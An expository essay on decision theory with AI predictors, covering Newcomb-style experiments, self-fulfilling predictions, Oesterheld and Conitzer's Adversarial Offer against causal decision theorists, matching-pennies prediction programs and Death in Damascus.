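In the version they fit to the data, q becomes the probability that a participant evaluates the choice in one way instead of another. If she treats her action as unconnected to what the AI anticipated, the advantage of taking one box is

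−S

which is a loss of $1 however accurate she thinks the AI is. This is CDT's answer. If she treats them as perfectly connected, the advantage is

2 × p × L − L − S

This is EDT's answer, and it is positive when p is above two-thirds. The model also allows for people choosing the worse option by mistake, which they do more often when the difference is small.

The allowance for error helps explain why so many people took one box when their average belief was 62%. By the evidential calculation, a person with that belief has an expected loss of only 28 cents from taking one box, so if people make errors at all, many should do it. With a random device and a belief of 50%, the expected loss is the full dollar, so one-boxing should be rarer, as it is in the data. But a noisy evidential reasoner would also be more likely to take one box the more accurate she thought the AI was, and evidence for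 that is missing.

Naito and Shirado compared four models by how well each predicts a participant's choice when fitted to everyone else's. A lower score is better.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Everyone tosses a coin | 830.39 |
| Causal evaluation only | 729.20 |
| Evidential evaluation only | 716.01 |
| Mixture of the two | 712.95 |

The mixture scores best, but only three points better than purely evidential reasoning. The typical probability it assigns to a participant's choice is 55.1%, compared with 55.0% for the evidential model. A gap this small is a weak basis for adding internal coherence to the explanation.

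The causal model was bound to fit the data poorly. Under CDT, one-boxing always costs a dollar, so the model must assign everyone the same probability of one-boxing whether the predictor is an AI or a wheel, but people clearly behaved differently with the two.

All four models score worse than a simpler one with no psychology in it. The simpler model gives each person in the AI conditions a 43.5% chance of one-boxing and everyone else a 15.3% chance, which were the observed shares. It would score about 670 on the same scale, far better than the winning mixture model. The mixture therefore captures only part of what made the AI and the random device so different for participants.

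The estimates of q also don't settle whether the AI made people reason more evidentially. The best estimate is 0.68 with the AI and 0.44 with the random device, but the plausible range for the random device is 0.08 to 0.84. This range is wide because both formulas give a loss of $1 at a believed accuracy of 50%, so the choices of people who thought the device was random provide almost no evidence of which formula they were using. Naito and Shirado put the probability that q was higher with the AI at 82.6% and acknowledge that this is not decisive.

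They also decline to call one-boxing irrational, since it can maximize expected money for someone who thinks her action and the prediction are linked. They hold that the AI changes how people decide. The choices fit about as well with a more modest explanation, that people reasoned evidentially, and carelessly, about a predictor they thought was somewhat better than chance.

### Predictions that make themselves true

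In Study 4, 201 people played five rounds and learned after each one what the AI had predicted and what they had won. The AI always predicted one-boxing for half of them and two-boxing for the other half, regardless of their choices. Participants did not know this. Their bonus was the average of their five results.

The share of people who took one box stayed about the same throughout when the AI always predicted one-boxing, but fell from just over half in the first round to about 31% in the last when it always predicted two-boxing. The second AI's apparent accuracy therefore rose from 48.5% to 69.3%, although its predictions never changed.

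The sociologist Robert Merton called a prediction that makes itself true a self-fulfilling prophecy. A prediction of two-boxing can work this way. When the AI predicts two-boxing, Box B is empty, so anyone who takes only Box B gets nothing. After a round or two, she is likely to start taking both boxes for the sure dollar, which makes the AI's prediction correct. A prediction of one-boxing doesn't have the same effect, because a full Box B rewards both choices. A one-boxer gets $3 and has little reason to change, while a two-boxer gets $4 and has even less.

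Naito and Shirado regard the rise in accuracy as consistent with predictive binding, but ordinary trial and error would produce it too. A participant who had noticed that Box B was always empty would take both boxes whether or not she thought anything was predicting her. One could separate the two explanations by adding a group for whom a random device happens to leave Box B empty every time.

An overall hit rate such as this 69.3% can also mislead. It is above the two-thirds threshold, so a newcomer who took it as R would calculate that EDT favours one box, but she would leave with nothing if she chose that way. The AI predicted two-boxing whatever people chose, so it was right about every two-boxer and wrong about every one-boxer. Neal's condition of equal accuracy for both choices is meant to exclude this problem.

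An AI used by a business could acquire a record like this without anyone intending it. If a platform never offers good work to people its AI predicts will apply for everything, those people have good reason to apply for everything, and the platform's data will then confirm the prediction. To find out whether the AI can tell people apart, the platform would have to give some of them priority despite the prediction and watch what they do.

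About 31% of participants were still taking one box in the fifth round, twice the share who did so with a random device in Study 2. Naito and Shirado conclude that people can keep believing in the AI despite repeated failure. They may be right, since those who kept taking one box still rated its accuracy above chance. But Study 2 had only one round, and Study 4 did not test a random device over five rounds for comparison. A few people may also have taken one box in later rounds as a gamble, thinking that the $3 was due to turn up.

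### Showing people the prediction

Unlike these studies, a dictator-game experiment used real forecasts by a trained AI, although nobody's payment depended on them. In a dictator game, one person divides a sum between herself and a stranger, who has no say. Gorny, Groos and Strobel (2024), in *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?*, trained a statistical model on about 15,700 earlier dictator-game decisions. The model used a person's age, sex, education, income, religiosity and a few other facts to predict whether she would give away up to 25% of the money, between 25% and 50%, or more than 50%.

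The model was right 61.71% of the time in testing. Participants read that this was an improvement of 85.1% over random guessing, which is true if guessing means picking one of the three ranges at random. But this made the model seem better at telling people apart than it was, because roughly 70% of the decisions in the data fell in the middle range, and always predicting that range would have been right more often than the model.

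The 754 participants each had 200 points, worth £2, to divide. All of them read about the AI. One group then saw its prediction and another group did not. The predictions took the form "You will send Player B between 51 and 100 Points".

Gorny and colleagues expected people to move away from the prediction. They assume that a person values believing in her own free will, and that doing something other than what the AI predicted strengthens this belief. Suppose the AI predicts the amount she would otherwise have given. Since that amount was already best for her, giving slightly more or less is almost as good, and it makes her feel less predictable. The prediction therefore leads her to give a different amount, which makes it wrong.

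She chooses an act partly for what it reveals about her, which looks like evidential reasoning. A follower of CDT could do the same, because she values the belief and her act causes her to hold it. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, she values what is in the box, and taking one box doesn't put anything there.

Contrary to expectation, people who saw the prediction were not significantly more likely to end up outside the predicted range. But they gave less on average, 31.46% compared with 35.83% for those who saw no prediction. Most of the predicted ranges are wide enough for someone to give less and still stay within them. Seeing the prediction pushed giving further below the predicted range only among people who scored high on a questionnaire about resenting restrictions, and Gorny and colleagues present this result as exploratory.

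It isn't clear that the prediction itself made people less generous. In a third group, participants learned that a human expert had tested the AI and decided whether they should see its prediction. Participants who were allowed to see it gave about as little as those who got the prediction directly, and participants who weren't gave slightly less, about 29%. Something other than reading a prediction about themselves must have affected the participants who didn't see one. Gorny and colleagues suggest that they resented having it withheld.

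Naito and Shirado describe an older experiment that did find defiance. In 1975, Hannah and others told people that a personality test had predicted which of two card designs they would prefer. Participants went against the prediction more often when told that it was fairly or highly accurate than when told that its accuracy was low. They lost nothing by going against it, whereas people in Naito and Shirado's studies who believed in the AI expected it to pay them for being one-boxers. People in those studies also could not defy the prediction, because they had not seen it.

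Telling people the forecast before they choose would turn Newcomb's problem into the version with transparent boxes, where followers of CDT and EDT alike take both boxes. An AI that did this would therefore be wrong about all such people except those for whom it left the box empty.

An AI's advice may affect people's choices less than its forecasts do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants decided on a real donation after talking with a chatbot, talking with another person or having no discussion. They rated the chatbots as more rational and more convincing than the human advisers, but their donations did not differ. The chatbots made no forecasts and the decision differed from the one in the dictator game, so the contrast between the two experiments is only suggestive.

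## A seller that profits from predicting its customer

In the cases so far, the AI gains nothing by predicting correctly. A company that could predict its customers would more likely use its forecasts to make money. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes an offer that a follower of CDT accepts even though she loses money on average and could refuse at no cost.

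### The Adversarial Offer

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's Adversarial Offer, a seller has two closed boxes, B1 and B2, for $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller, here an AI, predicted what she would do and put $3 in each box it expected her not to buy. If it predicted that she would buy B1, only B2 holds money, and if it predicted that she would buy nothing, both boxes do. She and the seller agree that the prediction is right with probability 0.75, and she cannot make a random choice that the seller could not predict.

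If she buys a box, it holds $3 only if the seller was wrong about her, so on average she gets

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

EDT values either purchase at this figure and buying nothing at $0, so the buyer declines. She also declines under FDT if the seller's forecast depends on the output of her reasoning, because if she decides on B1, the seller's model of her probably did too. If the seller only looks up her category, FDT most naturally agrees with CDT, as it does in Newcomb's problem with that kind of predictor.

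To see what CDT advises, let p1, p2 and p0 be her probabilities, before she decides, that the seller predicted B1, B2 or no purchase. They add up to 1. B1 is full unless the seller predicted B1, which has probability p0 + p2, and B2 is full with probability p0 + p1. Together these come to

(p0 + p2) + (p0 + p1) = 1 + p0

Two probabilities that add up to at least 1 cannot both be below one-half. Whatever she believes about the forecast, she must therefore think that at least one of the boxes is at least 50% likely to hold the money, and CDT values that box at

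0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50

or more. So she buys it. As soon as she has paid, she will agree with the seller that the box is probably empty and worth only 75 cents on average, and she knows in advance that she will think so. Yudkowsky and Soares trace such mistakes to the way a follower of CDT imagines her options: she treats the predictor as accurate about all her behaviour except the choice she is making now.

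Lewis could say of Newcomb's problem that he never had a chance at the million. The buyer here can't say the same of the 25 cents she loses, since she could have walked away with her money. This case is also harder to dismiss than Newcomb's problem as something a person will never face, because a seller who can predict followers of CDT has a reason to look for them.

### Any accuracy above one-half

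The seller doesn't need to be right 75% of the time. Let X be the prize it puts in a box and R its accuracy. Under CDT, some box is always worth at least X/2 − $1, so she buys whenever X is more than $2. She loses money on average if (1 − R) × X is less than $1. The seller therefore profits with any prize in the range

$2 < X < $1 / (1 − R)

and there are such prizes whenever R is above one-half.

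| Accuracy R | Prizes that work | Seller's average profit with a prize just over $2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | $2 to $2.04 | 2 cents |
| 0.6 | $2 to $2.50 | 20 cents |
| 0.75 | $2 to $4 | 50 cents |
| 0.9 | $2 to $10 | 80 cents |

A follower of CDT always buys one of the two boxes, so the seller could guess which one correctly half the time by tossing a coin. Any accuracy above 50% is enough for the seller to profit. The seller could use a record showing that 60% of similar customers buy the left-hand box, as long as the buyer didn't know about it. If she did, she would buy the right-hand box and find the money.

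### Paying to avoid one's own later choice

So far the buyer loses money only on average, and one time in four she makes $2. Oesterheld and Conitzer add an earlier step that makes the loss certain. The seller makes its prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday it tells the buyer that it will cancel Tuesday's offer if she pays $0.20. It hasn't tried to predict whether she will pay, and she can't commit on Monday to what she will do on Tuesday.

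If she follows CDT, she knows on Monday that she will buy a box on Tuesday. She isn't making that choice yet, so she judges the purchase as an onlooker would. The box will probably be empty, and she will lose 25 cents on average. Paying 20 cents is cheaper, so she pays, although refusing both offers would have cost her nothing. Philosophers call this a Dutch book, a set of deals that she accepts one by one by her own standards but that together guarantee a loss. She would pay whichever theory she followed on Monday, even EDT, if she expected to follow CDT on Tuesday.

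CDT's advice about signing a contract in Newcomb's problem also changes over time, but it changes because the AI examines the person. EDT's advice changes in a similar way in the version with transparent boxes, when the person sees the money. The seller, however, made its forecast on Sunday, and the only thing that changes between Monday and Tuesday is that the purchase becomes the customer's present choice.

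Spencer and Wells invented a similar case in *Why Take Both Boxes?*. A predictor called the Frustrater offers a person an envelope containing $40 or either of two boxes that together hold $100. If it predicted that she would take one of the boxes, it put all $100 in the other. If it predicted that she would take the envelope, it put $50 in each box. Since the boxes always total $100, at least one of them has an expected value of $50 or more under CDT. If she follows CDT, she therefore takes a box instead of the envelope and most likely gets nothing.

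Spencer's *An argument against causal decision theory* puts this choice in the second of two rooms. Anyone who enters the first room receives $35. A follower of CDT expects to pick an empty box in the second room, so she takes the $35, although she knows the second room contains $40 she could have had for certain. Spencer argues that a perfectly rational person would never do this, because she would not need to protect herself from her own later choices. The same argument counts against paying the 20 cents. *Frustration and Delay* describes a related case, in which a follower of CDT turns down a free $1,000 because it comes with a five-minute wait before she picks a box. The paper stresses that refusing makes her no better off in any other way.

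Spencer does not think a guaranteed loss always proves a theory wrong. He discusses a two-stage version of Newcomb's problem in which the person first takes one box or two and then bets on whether the predictor was right. If she follows CDT, she may face a guaranteed loss of $15 when another pair of choices would have guaranteed a gain of $25. Her earlier self does better by taking both boxes whatever the later self bets, and her later self does better by betting on the predictor whatever the earlier self took. The two selves are like players in a prisoner's dilemma, and Spencer finds both choices reasonable. He does not think this defence applies to the two rooms, because by CDT's calculations both selves value every option in the second room above the $35 in the first.

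*Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024) argues that the assumptions that make EDT and CDT inconsistent over time also make every theory that satisfies two attractive postulates inconsistent. If so, inconsistency alone is a weak reason to prefer one of CDT's rivals. However, this defence does not cover the 25-cent loss on Tuesday, which involves only one decision.

### Randomization and the seller's counters

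Suppose the buyer has a fair coin and the seller cannot predict how it will land. She buys B1 on heads and B2 on tails. If the seller filled only one box, she has an even chance of getting it, so she gains 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 on average. If it filled both, she gains $2. The coin is therefore worth at least 50 cents to her, and a buyer who follows EDT, who would otherwise decline the boxes, should toss it. *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023) uses EDT to reach a similar recommendation for Death in Damascus, a problem where a man must avoid the city where Death expects to find him.

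CDT gives her less reason to use the coin. It values a toss at the average of the two boxes, which can't be more than the value of the better one. If she thinks one box is even slightly more likely to be full, she buys that one. If she thinks they are equally likely, CDT permits the toss but doesn't require it, and a person who settles ties alphabetically will buy B1 every time. The seller could also prevent ties by always leaving an extra cent in B1.

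Even if the seller can't predict how the coin will land, it may be able to predict that a buyer will toss one, and it can respond by leaving both boxes empty. A buyer who tosses her coin anyway then loses the whole dollar. Nozick included a similar rule in Newcomb's problem, and Neal found it unmotivated, but a seller has an obvious motive in profit. The rule may also lose the seller some sales, because the case for buying relied on at least one box being full. A follower of CDT who suspects that the seller expects her to randomize may now think both boxes are empty and keep her money.

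A seller that can watch her choose avoids this problem. It fills the boxes according to its prediction as before, but takes the money out if it sees her toss a coin. Tossing now causes the boxes to be empty, so CDT advises against it. She then faces the original offer, buys a box without tossing, and loses 25 cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer add that a more futuristic seller might detect the brain activity of somebody silently reciting "eeny, meeny, miny, moe". They see no reason to think this is less realistic than predicting a choice.

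Neal suspects that offers like this may be impossible to set up for people who really follow CDT, because their reasoning is itself a way of randomizing. His example is a two-stage Newcomb problem similar to the one Spencer discusses. A display shows the person's current choice, a button switches it, and the choice becomes final at a moment she can't time exactly. Whenever she leans toward one choice, she comes to think the predictor foresaw it, so the other looks better and she presses the button. The final choice depends on details such as whether she was thinking about dinner or fidgeting in an uncomfortable chair, so only a detailed simulation of her could predict it. A rule against randomizing would therefore in effect forbid her to use CDT.

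Neal leaves open whether this argument extends to the Adversarial Offer. If it does, it protects only buyers who keep deliberating until the deadline. Someone who picks the box that first looks better and stops thinking remains easier to predict. The argument would also not protect a computer program with no source of randomness if the seller has a copy of its code. Oesterheld and Conitzer use this example and find it unsatisfactory to say that such a program could not be following CDT.

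### Ratifiability and staying undecided

Some defenders of CDT add the requirement that a choice be ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best by CDT's calculation once the person knows she will make it. Taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem passes this test because it is the dominant choice. No choice in the Adversarial Offer passes. The table assumes that a wrong prediction by the seller is equally likely to be either of the other two choices.

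| What she knows she will do | Value of B1 | Value of B2 | Value of buying nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy B1 | −$0.25 | $1.63 | $0 |
| Buy B2 | $1.63 | −$0.25 | $0 |
| Buy nothing | $1.63 | $1.63 | $0 |

Even declining fails the test, because if she knows that she will decline, she should think that the seller probably foresaw this and filled both boxes. An unforeseeable fair coin would give her a ratifiable choice, since knowing that she will toss it gives her no reason to prefer either box. But if the seller leaves the boxes empty for people it predicts will randomize, tossing the coin isn't ratifiable either, because she then expects to find nothing and would rather keep her dollar. The requirement rules out the losing purchase but leaves her with no recommendation.

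In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz defends CDT, arguing that this is roughly the right result. He objects that Oesterheld and Conitzer have the buyer choose using the beliefs she held before deliberating. On the version of CDT he prefers, an option has to be best by her beliefs at the time of choice, so she can't rationally buy either box or decline to buy, and should remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how her indecision will end, the buyer profits on average and has no reason to pay the 20 cents on Monday.

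Schwarz points out that she then does better than a follower of EDT, who declines and gets nothing. This comparison makes CDT look somewhat better than it should, because indecision that the seller can't foresee works like the coin, and a follower of EDT who could choose this way would do so too.

If the seller can foresee how the buyer's indecision will end, none of her options is stable, including staying undecided. Schwarz says that not buying is still intuitively better than buying, and that the problem would then disappear. He could also understand someone who held that rationality doesn't settle the choice. In that case, he thinks it is fine for a person to pay the 20 cents if she knows she is inclined to buy a box, a choice he considers stupid. He and his opponents therefore largely agree on what the buyer should do, but he relies on intuition to prefer not buying where his version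 of CDT no longer provides an answer.

### Committing on Monday

The 20-cent trap works only if the buyer cannot commit herself on Monday. Suppose she could sign a contract to buy nothing on Tuesday. The contract wouldn't change what is in the boxes, but it would prevent a purchase on which she expects to lose 25 cents. If the opt-out is also available, she should be willing to pay up to 20 cents for the contract. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, a follower of CDT only loses money by signing a contract after the forecast.

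However, the contract helps only if it is the only one available. If she could also bind herself to buy B1 or B2, then on Monday she would use CDT to compare the contracts, find that one of the purchases was worth 50 cents or more, and commit to it, making Tuesday's mistake a day early. Before Sunday's forecast, her contract could still affect what the seller predicts, so CDT would recommend binding herself to buy nothing, or to toss a coin if she had one whose outcome the seller couldn't predict.

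Oesterheld and Conitzer consider building the commitment into CDT, so that on Tuesday the buyer follows the policy she would have committed to on Monday. She then never pays the 20 cents, because refusing both offers is better whatever the boxes hold, but she still buys a box. The revised theory also has odd consequences in other problems. If it recommends the policy she would have chosen before the first decision in a problem, her choice between one box and two on Saturday may depend on whether she had to decide on Thursday about eating a peppermint. It is also unclear what she should do on Tuesday if the Monday offer goes to her husband, who shares her beliefs and bank account.

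### More cautious versions of causal decision theory

Another repair drops the assumption that she has a single probability for each forecast. With imprecise probabilities, she considers several sets of probabilities at once, including one under which B1 is probably empty and one under which B2 is. She then judges each option by the set that is worst for it. Each purchase loses money on average under at least one set, and declining loses nothing under any, so she declines. In Newcomb's problem she still takes both boxes, because that is better under every set. If she knew that the seller had tossed a coin to choose which box to fill, she would have a single probability for each box and would buy. Oesterheld and Conitzer regard imprecise probabilities as one of the more promising changes to CDT. The change conflicts with the traditional view that a rational person always accepts at least one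 of two complementary bets, but the Adversarial Offer exploits people who hold that view.

Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, keeps the single probabilities and makes the person averse to risk. He uses a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak that gives less weight to the chance of a better outcome, for example by squaring its probability. Suppose a person facing the Frustrater thinks the probability is one-half that it predicted the envelope and one-quarter for each box. Each box would be worth $50 to her without risk aversion, but squaring lowers that to $31.25, so she takes the envelope. She is then also happy to enter the second room. Solomon accepts that this doesn't work for every set of beliefs, since a person who is sure enough that the Frustrater predicted the envelope will still prefer a box.

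If she thinks a box in the Adversarial Offer is 50% likely to be full, the same weights make buying it worth 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25, so she declines. The seller can respond by raising the prize, but to be certain of a sale it has to offer more than $4. With a prize that large, it makes money only if its accuracy is above 0.75, whereas without her risk aversion it would need only to be above 0.5. An AI that was right 90% of the time could still profit from her.

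Other philosophers have tried to design theories that recommend both taking two boxes in Newcomb's problem and taking the envelope from the Frustrater. Borchert and Spencer show in *Newcomb, Frustrated* how hard this is. Under a theory that Gallow proposed, a person compares two options by how much worse off she would expect to be for having taken each rather than the other. The theory recommends the envelope when the boxes hold $100 between them but a box when they hold $200, even though the Frustrater is just as reliable. The same comparison favours buying in the Adversarial Offer, because a buyer expects to be 25 cents worse off than if she had declined, while a person who declines expects to be $1.63 worse off than if she had bought.

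Spencer's alternative uses a causal calculation when that gives a stable answer and otherwise moves towards an evidential one. Borchert and Spencer give a counterexample. A person may take either of two frustrated boxes, take an envelope, or pay $20 for the same envelope. A second predictor has added $40 to the envelope and to each box if it predicted that she would pay. The frustrated boxes make the causal calculation unstable, so the theory uses the evidential one and recommends paying for an envelope she could take for free. A committed two-boxer would object to that just as she objects to leaving the $1,000.

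### A standing rule for the buyer

A person can protect herself without deciding which theory is right. She can adopt a rule of declining any offer that pays her only if a better-informed predictor has misjudged her. EDT recommends following this rule in the Adversarial Offer, and so does FDT if the seller models her reasoning. CDT recommends adopting it before the seller gathers its information, because adopting it then can affect the prediction. Schwarz, who defends CDT, also thinks she shouldn't buy.

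The rule is hard to keep. If the seller predicts refusals as accurately as purchases, both boxes are full three times out of four when the buyer declines, and either would then have earned her $2. A follower of CDT who reconsiders the rule on Tuesday will therefore expect to gain $1.63 from either box, and will buy one. The rule helps her only if she does not reconsider it, and the seller may well be able to predict whether she will.

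Declining can also cost her money. With a $3 prize, buying loses money on average only if the seller's accuracy is above two-thirds. If the seller is right 60% of the time, she gives up an average of 20 cents by declining. But the seller chooses the prize, and it usually has much better information about its own record than she does. If it sets the prize to make a profit, an offer of $3 is a sign that its accuracy is above two-thirds.

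The rule doesn't have to apply to ordinary shopping. A shop that correctly predicts which coat a buyer will like can profit from the sale while she gets a coat she values at more than its price. In the Adversarial Offer, whatever the seller gains the buyer loses, so her only reason to buy is the hope that the seller has predicted her wrongly. If she can choose a box by tossing a coin that the seller can neither predict nor watch, she can make an exception to the rule and gain at least 50 cents on average, as long as the seller hasn't left the boxes empty because it expected her to use a coin.

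## Games the AI wins by guessing the person's move

In matching pennies, two players each secretly choose heads or tails. One player wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ. Suppose an AI wins on a match and the stake is $1 a round. The AI plays whatever it predicts the person will play, so if its accuracy is R, she loses $1 with probability R and wins $1 with probability 1 − R. Her average result is

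(1 − R) × $1 − R × $1 = −(2R − 1) × $1

She loses an average of 40 cents a round when the AI's accuracy is 0.7 and 98 cents when it is 0.99. If she tosses a fair coin that the AI can't predict, the AI is right half the time whatever it plays, so her average loss is zero.

Pavlovic, Seidel and Yahia (2015), in *Testing Randomness by Matching Pennies*, point out that a player who simply alternates between heads and tails plays each half the time but is completely predictable. Their subtler example is a player who writes out the counting numbers in binary and plays the digits in order. In the long run, this produces every short pattern as often as a coin would, but an opponent who spots the rule still wins every round.

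In rock-paper-scissors, the AI plays the move that beats the one it predicts. If its wrong predictions are split evenly between the other two moves, half of them lead to a tie and half to a win for the person. Her average result is then (1 − R)/2 − R dollars, which is zero when the accuracy R is one-third and a loss of 25 cents when it is one-half. She can again avoid losing on average by choosing each move with equal probability, as long as the AI can't predict the random choice.

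### How predictable people are without a coin

In the early 1950s David Hagelbarger, an engineer at Bell Labs, built a machine to play matching pennies against his colleagues. According to Stanton's *The Aaronson Oracle*, the machine kept track of whether it had won the round before last, whether it had then repeated its play, and whether it had won the last round. These three facts made eight possible situations, and a counter for each one recorded whether repeating had been working. The counters ranged from minus three to plus three, so old rounds soon stopped mattering.

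Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, built a simpler version with about half as many relays. It looked for patterns in the player's moves, assumed they would continue, and moved at random when it had not yet seen a pattern repeat. When the engineers connected the two machines through an umpire machine, Shannon's won by about 55 to 45. The final score on his machine is 5,010 wins for the machine and 3,507 for its human players. If each round had been a $1 bet, the players would have lost about 18 cents a round on average, though nobody controlled who played or how hard they tried.

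Shannon also calculated that perfect play could beat his machine three times out of four, but this required keeping track of everything in the machine's memory, which hardly anyone could do in their head. A player with a copy of the program could therefore win 50 cents a round, while one who chose by flipping a coin would only break even. Flipping a coin is better for a player who doesn't know how her opponent works.

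Scott Aaronson later wrote a program that guesses whether a person will press "f" or "d" next. It was right 70% to 80% of the time, which would cost a player 40 to 60 cents a round. Aaronson couldn't beat it himself, although he knew exactly how it worked. He says most people alternate too often when they try to be random. But the program was right exactly 50% of the time against one student.

A newer program beat 27 of 30 volunteers in *Beating humans in a penny-matching game* (2019). We can't infer its accuracy from this, because even a small advantage is usually enough to win a long match. People playing rock-paper-scissors often repeat a move that has just won and change one that has just lost, according to earlier work reviewed in *Exploring the Role of Theory of Mind in Human Decision Making* (2025). They can exploit programs that follow simple patterns like these but often struggle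 against more complex ones.

Competition seems to make people somewhat less predictable. *Challenging local realism with human choices* (2018), a physics experiment that needed unpredictable human choices, had people play against a program that looked at no more than their last three moves. It cites earlier evidence that people show fewer biases in such games than when they are asked for a random sequence. *Toward an Origin of Human Randomness* (2026) describes a similar "interaction-driven enhancement" in nine people, who were less predictable when they played 300-move matches of rock-paper-scissors against each other than when they played against a program that moved at random. Nine people are too few to say much about people in general. The instructions also wrongly said that random play wins most often against a random opponent. Every way of playing wins a third of the time against such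 an opponent, so participants who suspected they were facing one had no reason to be unpredictable.

These programs are all far less sophisticated than current AI. A stronger model with more of a person's history might predict her better, but these experiments can't show by how much.

Asking a chatbot to pick a move "at random" works less well than flipping a coin. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) had language models play rock-paper-scissors against a program that knew the probabilities they gave to each move. The aligned models, which had further training after learning to predict text, did worse than the base models. They were also more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss.

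### How many coin tosses a long match requires

A person who tosses a coin a few times and builds the rest of her moves from the results can still lose almost every round. Suppose she turns ten tosses into a plan for 1,000 rounds, and the AI knows her method but not the results. There are only 1,024 possible plans. Each round, the AI looks at the next move in every plan that fits her moves so far and guesses the more common one. Whenever it is wrong, it can rule out at least half of the remaining plans. After ten mistakes only one plan is left, so she wins at most ten rounds and loses at least $980 overall.

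Hubáček, Naor and Ullman (2018), in *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?*, study repeated games where one player's gain is the other's loss and even a single round calls for randomness. They prove that in any such game, a player who wants to be safe against an opponent with unlimited computing power needs a number of random bits (results of fair coin tosses) that grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

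There is an exception because real opponents have limited computing power. A cryptographic pseudorandom generator turns a short random key into a long sequence that no feasible computation can tell apart from real coin tosses. If such generators exist, a person can toss a coin to make a key, keep it secret, and let a computer produce her moves from it. Hubáček and colleagues note that no one has proved such generators exist, and show that if they don't, an efficient program could exploit her.

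### Death in Damascus

In matching pennies, the person would like a coin to flip. Philosophers have debated whether causal decision theory (CDT) lets her pay for one, using a story with higher stakes. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt, 2019) quotes Gibbard and Harper's version, in which a man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. He flees to Aleppo, where Death had expected to find him. Death works from an appointment book, written weeks ahead from reliable predictions, and a person dies only if she is in the city written there.

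This game has the same structure as matching pennies, but it is played once and her life is at stake. If she decides on Aleppo, she has evidence that Death will be there, so under CDT Damascus looks better. Once she leans towards Damascus, Aleppo looks better. Armendt describes how a person who keeps updating her beliefs in this way can come to think Death is equally likely to be in either city. She then has no reason to prefer either city and has to break the tie somehow.

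The theories disagree when the person would rather avoid the journey. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023) gives survival a value of 10 and the ride to Aleppo a value of −1. Under evidential decision theory, the person stays, because Death will probably be wherever she is and staying saves her the ride. Yudkowsky and Soares reach the same verdict with functional decision theory. Under causal decision theory, let x be her probability that Death is in Aleppo. Staying is worth 10x and fleeing is worth 9(1 − x) − x, or 9 − 10x. The two are equal when x is 0.45, so her deliberation settles at a roughly 45% chance of fleeing. (Khan gives 47.4%, which doesn't fit these values.) If Death can predict how she breaks the tie, she sometimes makes the ride and still almost always dies.

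Khan mainly asks whether the tickle defence can bring EDT into line with CDT here. She examines a version in which the person learns about her own beliefs and desires by deliberating. This version leads to two-boxing in Newcomb's problem regardless of how the details are filled in, but the result in Death in Damascus depends on them.

### Paying Death's victim to toss a coin

In "Dicing with Death" (2014), Arif Ahmed adds a merchant who sells the use of a fair coin for a small fee. Death can predict whether she will use the coin, but not how it will land. Lu, in *On Dicing with Death*, sets out Ahmed's argument in detail. With survival again worth 10, no cost of travel and a fee of d, CDT values her options at

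Damascus: 10x

Aleppo: 10(1 − x)

Coin: 5 − d

The first two values add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more. Under CDT, one of the cities therefore has a higher value than the coin, whatever she believes about where Death is and even if the fee is only a cent.

If Death is right 99% of the time, either city is worth 0.1 under EDT and the coin is worth 5 − d, so she should be willing to pay up to 4.9 for the coin. FDT gives the same figures if Death's prediction depends on her reasoning, because settling on a city then makes Death likely to be there. About 10 of every 1,000 people who choose a city without the coin survive, compared with about 500 of every 1,000 who toss it.

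The argument also works for matching pennies. A follower of CDT assigns heads and tails expected values that add up to zero, so she always values one of them at least as highly as a free coin toss. She therefore won't pay even a cent to use the coin, although without it she loses 2R − 1 dollars a round on average. The buyer in the Adversarial Offer undervalues a coin for the same reason.

Yudkowsky and Soares call it "wildly irrational" for someone who values survival at $1,000,000 to give up an even chance of surviving in order to save a dollar. *Cheating Death in Damascus* uses Ahmed's case to argue that CDT considers too few of the ways outcomes can depend on a choice, and offers FDT as the remedy.

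A follower of CDT who could commit tonight to tossing the coin tomorrow should pay almost as much for that commitment as a follower of EDT would pay for the coin, even though Death has already written in the book. As with the buyer's contract on Monday, this holds only if she can't commit to a particular city instead.

### Replies from defenders of causal decision theory

One reply is that she doesn't need the merchant, because being undecided already makes her unpredictable. The blog post *Dicing with death*, by a self-described friend of CDT, gives the following average scores for when Death can foresee how her indecision will end and when Death can't.

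| Death can foresee | Follower of CDT | Follower of EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor how indecision ends | 5 | 5 − d |
| Only the coin | 5 | 0 |
| Only how indecision ends | 0 | 5 − d |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

CDT does better in the first two cases and worse only in the third, which is the one Ahmed has in mind. But as in the Adversarial Offer, a follower of EDT who could use her indecision to randomize for free would do just as well in those two cases.

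For the third case, the post argues that CDT doesn't really recommend indecision. A person who knows that Death can foresee how her indecision will end expects to die, so any definite choice looks better to her than staying undecided. But if she becomes sure she will toss the coin, each city is equally likely to be safe, and she would rather pick one and save the fee. This leaves her with no stable option, which the post treats as awkward but not absurd. In its example, she must give up both arms to toss the coin. EDT could still recommend the toss, yet a person who was confident that she would toss it could have had the same chance of survival with her arms intact by going straight to Aleppo. The post concedes that tossing the coin is the best of the unstable choices, so its practical advice is close to Ahmed's.

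Lu doubts that the case makes sense without an account of how Death predicts. He argues that records of her past behaviour wouldn't help Death, because she has never been in this situation. A perfect simulation of her reasoning wouldn't help either, because her reasoning under CDT ends in a tie, and so would the simulation.

The matching-pennies programs weaken this objection. They predict how people choose when neither option is better, without simulating those people, and they can't predict a coin toss. If Death's predictions were 75% accurate, a person who chose a city herself would survive a quarter of the time, so tossing a coin would double her chance of survival. However, the programs learn from a series of the same person's earlier moves, and Death meets her only once.

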